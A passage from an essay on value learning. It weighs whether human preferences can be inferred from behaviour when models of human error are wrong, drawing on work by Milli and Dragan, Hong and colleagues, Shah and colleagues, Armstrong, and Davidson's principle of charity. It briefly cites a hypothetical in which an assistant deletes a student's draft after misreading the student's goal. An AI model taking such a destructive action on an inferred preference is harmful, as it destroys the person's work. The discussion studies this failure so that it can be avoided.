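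Milli and Dragan also show that a model that predicts people better can be worse for inferring what they want. In a dessert version of their example, three of nine customers want cake and six want fruit. Of the three who want cake, two say "cake" and one says "I don't mind". Of the six who want fruit, four say "fruit" and two say "I don't mind". Model A correctly assumes that people who want fruit say "I don't mind" a third of the time. Model B wrongly assumes they say it two-thirds of the time. Both models are right about people who want cake.

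Suppose an observer starts with even odds for each customer. Only the three who don't mind are hard to judge. Model A gives each a 50% chance of wanting fruit, so it assigns a probability of 12.5% to the truth about all three. Model B gives each a 67% chance of wanting fruit, so it assigns 14.8%. The less accurate model does better because its error compensates for the observer's even odds, which ignore that fruit is twice as popular as cake. If he started with the right odds of two to one, model A would assign 14.8% and model B 12.8%. Improving one assumption can therefore make the result worse while another is still wrong, and the observer can't detect this unless he already knows what some people want.

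Milli and Dragan draw a conclusion close to the sceptic's. Researchers began learning goals from people because goals are hard to write down, but they could then have to write down an accurate model of people, which may be even harder.

### How wrong the error model can be

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small mistake in the model can distort what we infer someone wants. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result about this and one encouraging one.

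The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, like the force on a steering wheel. However closely the observer's model must match the real person, there is a possible person who matches it that closely but for whom the squared error in his estimate exceeds half the largest possible value. The proof constructs this person by giving her a strong quirk about exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

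The encouraging result rules out such quirks by assuming that behaviour changes smoothly with reward. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to her never makes her switch to vanilla. (The technical condition is strong log-concavity, and they found a simple navigation problem in which it fails.) In that case

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour.

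The constant c measures how sharply the probability of a person's behaviour depends on her reward function. Halving the KL divergence halves the maximum possible error.

Their experiments are consistent with the encouraging result. In one, ten people tried to land a spacecraft in a game and often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these people, then tried to infer the program's goal using a series of models ranging from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred goal, and there was no sign that a small mistake in the model caused a large error.

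However, the bound doesn't answer the sceptic. Hong and colleagues assume that the correct model of a person would identify her reward function, but the theorem about planners casts doubt on this for anyone who doesn't already have that model. The bound also depends on the model's error at the person's *true* reward, which an observer can't measure without knowing what she wants. Suppose H4 is right, so Ana wants cake by 2 and says "fruit" for approval. An observer who thinks she is sincere infers that she wants fruit by 2 and predicts her phone answers perfectly. At her true reward, his model would predict "fruit" 12% of the time instead of 88%, a divergence of 1.5.

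Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they conclude that very mild mistakes in the model can cause very large errors. Their other paper, which warned about errors in modelling how people discount the future, finds that the Boltzmann model is robust to several other kinds of misspecification, while the assumption of perfect choice is robust to none.

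Hong and colleagues have a bound for errors about discounting, but it can be too loose to be reassuring. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 in the model and 0.989 in reality, it allows a divergence of about 73. Getting Ana's phone answers exactly backwards gave a divergence of only 1.5. The encouraging evidence therefore comes mainly from the experiments, which tested a few kinds of error in simple games.

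### Assumptions that are weaker or testable

The sceptic is right that some assumption always remains, but some assumptions are much safer than others. The assumption that nothing tempts Ana at the counter is a strong claim about one situation. We assume less if we suppose only that her lunches, phone answers and shopping lists are not all misleading in the same way, and this weaker assumption becomes more useful as we add other kinds of evidence.

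Suppose the biases in different channels average zero, each has a typical size of σ, and the correlation between any two is ρ. The average of k channels then has a typical error of

σ × √[ρ + (1 − ρ) / k].

If σ is 2 and the biases are unrelated, four channels reduce the typical error to 1 and sixteen reduce it to 0.5. If the correlation is 0.5, the error stays above 1.4 however many channels there are. Ana's wish to look healthy could correlate the biases by affecting what she tells her friend, writes in a survey and eats in front of colleagues. The friend would learn more from an anonymous purchase than from a third conversation, because the purchase would probably be biased for a different reason. The friend must still assume that the biases average zero, and cannot confirm this from the channels alone.

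Other assumptions can fail a test. Suppose the friend thinks that Ana exaggerates her liking for every healthy food by the same amount on the phone, and that the counter also distorts every such choice equally. The difference between the two channels should then be the same for every pair of foods.

| Choice | At the counter | On the phone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit over cake | −2 | +2 | 4 |
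| Nuts over crisps | −1 | +3 | 4 |
| Salad over chips | −3 | −1 | 2 |

The first two rows fit his assumption and the third refutes it. If the third difference had also been 4, the data would have supported a constant bias, and he could have concluded that her preference for nuts over crisps is 1 stronger than her preference for fruit over cake. He still wouldn't have known whether she wants either healthy food. A test like this can reveal the pattern of the biases but not their overall level.

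The friend can also design situations in which the accounts disagree, as when he showed Ana that the fruit was fresh. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies this in a setting where a person's actions depend both on an unknown environment and on a distorted reading of the evidence. Watching can't reveal which of the two produced the actions, but intervening can provide the missing information. When a language model acted as the observer, it scored how likely each user was to be biased. The scores' ability to rank biased users above unbiased ones peaked at 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's yes-or-no verdicts were less accurate, so it had trouble choosing a cutoff score. The results come from simulations under set assumptions, and the paper warns that a correct belief can look like a bias.

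### Measuring errors where the goal is known

If the friend already knew what Ana wanted in some cases, he could measure her biases directly. Suppose he knows that she dislikes liquorice by 3, but she tells a host that she likes it by 1, so her politeness adds 4 to her answer. If he subtracts 4 from her phone answer about fruit, he gets −2 and concludes that she wants cake. This is right if she is as polite to him about fruit as she was to the host about liquorice. But if she is frank with her friends, her phone answer was already true and the correction makes it false.

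Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a whole planner in this way. To show why this is needed, they describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student was probably too optimistic. An observer who attributes the missed deadline to a weakness for immediate rewards may infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and an assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so the student can write it again.

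Their program first trained a neural network to reproduce how each simulated agent turned known rewards into behaviour on navigation tasks. It then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the agent's behaviour on new tasks. Some agents gave in to nearby rewards, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and others planned only a short way ahead.

Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong one, but this gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planning method with a neural network. Shah and colleagues expected the approach to improve with better networks, so their results are better evidence about the neural networks of 2019 than about what calibration can achieve.

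The more lasting difficulty is the assumption that an agent plans the same way on sufficiently similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different habits in different areas of life. The assumption alone also doesn't stop an observer from inferring the opposite of what the person wants. To rule that out, the observer must also know the rewards for some tasks or assume that the person is reasonably good at getting what she wants.

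Ghosal and colleagues, who fitted β separately for each channel, provide some evidence on when a fitted value transfers to a new task. For simulated people who were too optimistic, the best β varied considerably from one goal to another, so a value measured on one task could mislead on the next. For simulated people who were short-sighted, it stayed almost the same. But when they were extremely short-sighted, even the best β didn't let the program recover what they wanted, because every candidate goal explained their behaviour about equally well.

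Another limit is that researchers must assign people a goal, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult outside settings such as driving simulators. Even when people adopt the goal, their behavior may not reveal the errors that matter most. If Ana earned points for collecting pictures of fruit, researchers could measure how often her hand slips or how badly she misjudges a distance. But they would learn little about temptation, because a picture of cake doesn't tempt her as cake does, or about flattery, because she has no reason to hide that she likes points.

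### People's own judgements of their mistakes

People often say which of their choices were mistakes. Ana might tell her friend, "I always give in at the counter, and I wish I didn't." Stuart Armstrong proposes building on such judgements in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a follow-up to the theorem. Since people already share many normative assumptions, he suggests extracting these and giving them to a program that could apply them to anyone. He considers the problem manageable in practice, though impossible in theory.

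Armstrong returns to Alice, the poker player who calls a bet because she wants either the money or her opponent's love. He argues that most people could tell which from how she flirts or what she tells her closest friends only because they already assume a great deal about how people in love behave. An Alice who wants love could act in every situation exactly like one who wants money, though such an Alice wouldn't be human by our usual standards.

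In the discussion below the essay, one reader objects that the assumptions people use are as hard to identify as their preferences. To learn how Ana judges mistakes, an observer must interpret what she says about them, including her remark about giving in. She would make the same remark if she wanted cake and sought approval. In the counting argument, her judgement of her own errors is therefore another channel with its own bias.

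Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of questions and have blind spots about their own biases. They conclude that an observer can't simply adopt a person's view of her own rationality, because that view depends on her history and on how she was asked about it.

Armstrong concedes in the discussion that extracting people's assumptions is no easier than extracting their preferences, but he thinks an observer can do it by looking inside the agent. The theorem covers only an agent's behavior, and two agents can behave the same way for different reasons. In a poker example from the original paper, one program estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. Another estimates it from her opponent's manner and calls if it is below half. Both call in this hand, but the first appears to want money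 and the second appears to want to lose.

This gets round the theorem because the observer now has information that isn't in the policy, but he also has to know what the parts of the program mean. He must trust that the quantity labelled as the chance of winning really is one, and a brain has no labels. The same reader points out that when Ana imagines what her friend wants, her brain represents his preferences as well as her own, so the observer needs a rule for telling them apart. Armstrong admits that the neuroscience his approach would require is still close to science fiction. The reader still considers Armstrong's approach the most promising one for learning values.

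An observer could also stipulate that what Ana calls a mistake on reflection *is* a mistake, rather than treat her remark as evidence about a hidden fact. Armstrong leans this way when he argues that people's shared assumptions are part of what human values are. A stipulation needs no evidence, so the objection about hidden biases no longer applies in the same form. But the observer then has to decide how much reflection counts, and whether a remark made to please a friend counts at all. The reader also rejects a machine that acts on his present view of someone's values, because he could have reached that view through bad information or confused philosophy.

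### Charity in understanding speech

The philosopher Donald Davidson considered a similar problem in the 1970s when he asked how someone could come to understand a completely unknown language. The listener can observe which sentences people accept as true in which circumstances, but what people accept depends on both what the sentences mean and what the speakers believe. If a speaker points at a pear and says an unfamiliar word, the word may mean "pear", or it may mean "apple" and the speaker may think the pear is an apple. Davidson argued that the listener has to assume that speakers are mostly right, as the listener judges it, about the things around them, which is known as the *principle of charity*. Without this assumption, the listener could give the words almost any meaning by attributing enough false beliefs to the speaker.

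David Lewis posed a broader version of the problem. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man and having to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis thought several principles must guide the answer. One is that the man's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does. Another, also called charity, is that both his beliefs and his desires should be roughly the ones that someone with his life history ought to have.

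On this view, the friend couldn't have used Ana's words to avoid assumptions about her rationality, because he needed such assumptions to understand them. This supports the sceptic's claim that the assumption has only moved, but it also makes the claim less damaging. Anyone who takes "fruit" to mean fruit has already assumed that Ana is broadly sensible and that her words usually fit her circumstances. That is enough to rule out the possibility that she loathes fruit and praises it because her planner runs backwards. The sceptic relies on the same assumption when he expects others to understand his objection.

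Charity doesn't help the friend choose between H3, where Ana thinks the fruit is spoiled, and H5, where she makes this up. He has to understand her words the same way in both cases, because a lie about fruit works only if "fruit" and "spoiled" have their ordinary meanings. Davidson's principle also allows a speaker to be wrong or insincere sometimes, provided that most of what she says makes sense. To judge whether Ana is being insincere here, the friend needs to know how often people like her make excuses about dessert and whether she would have had a reason to make one to him.
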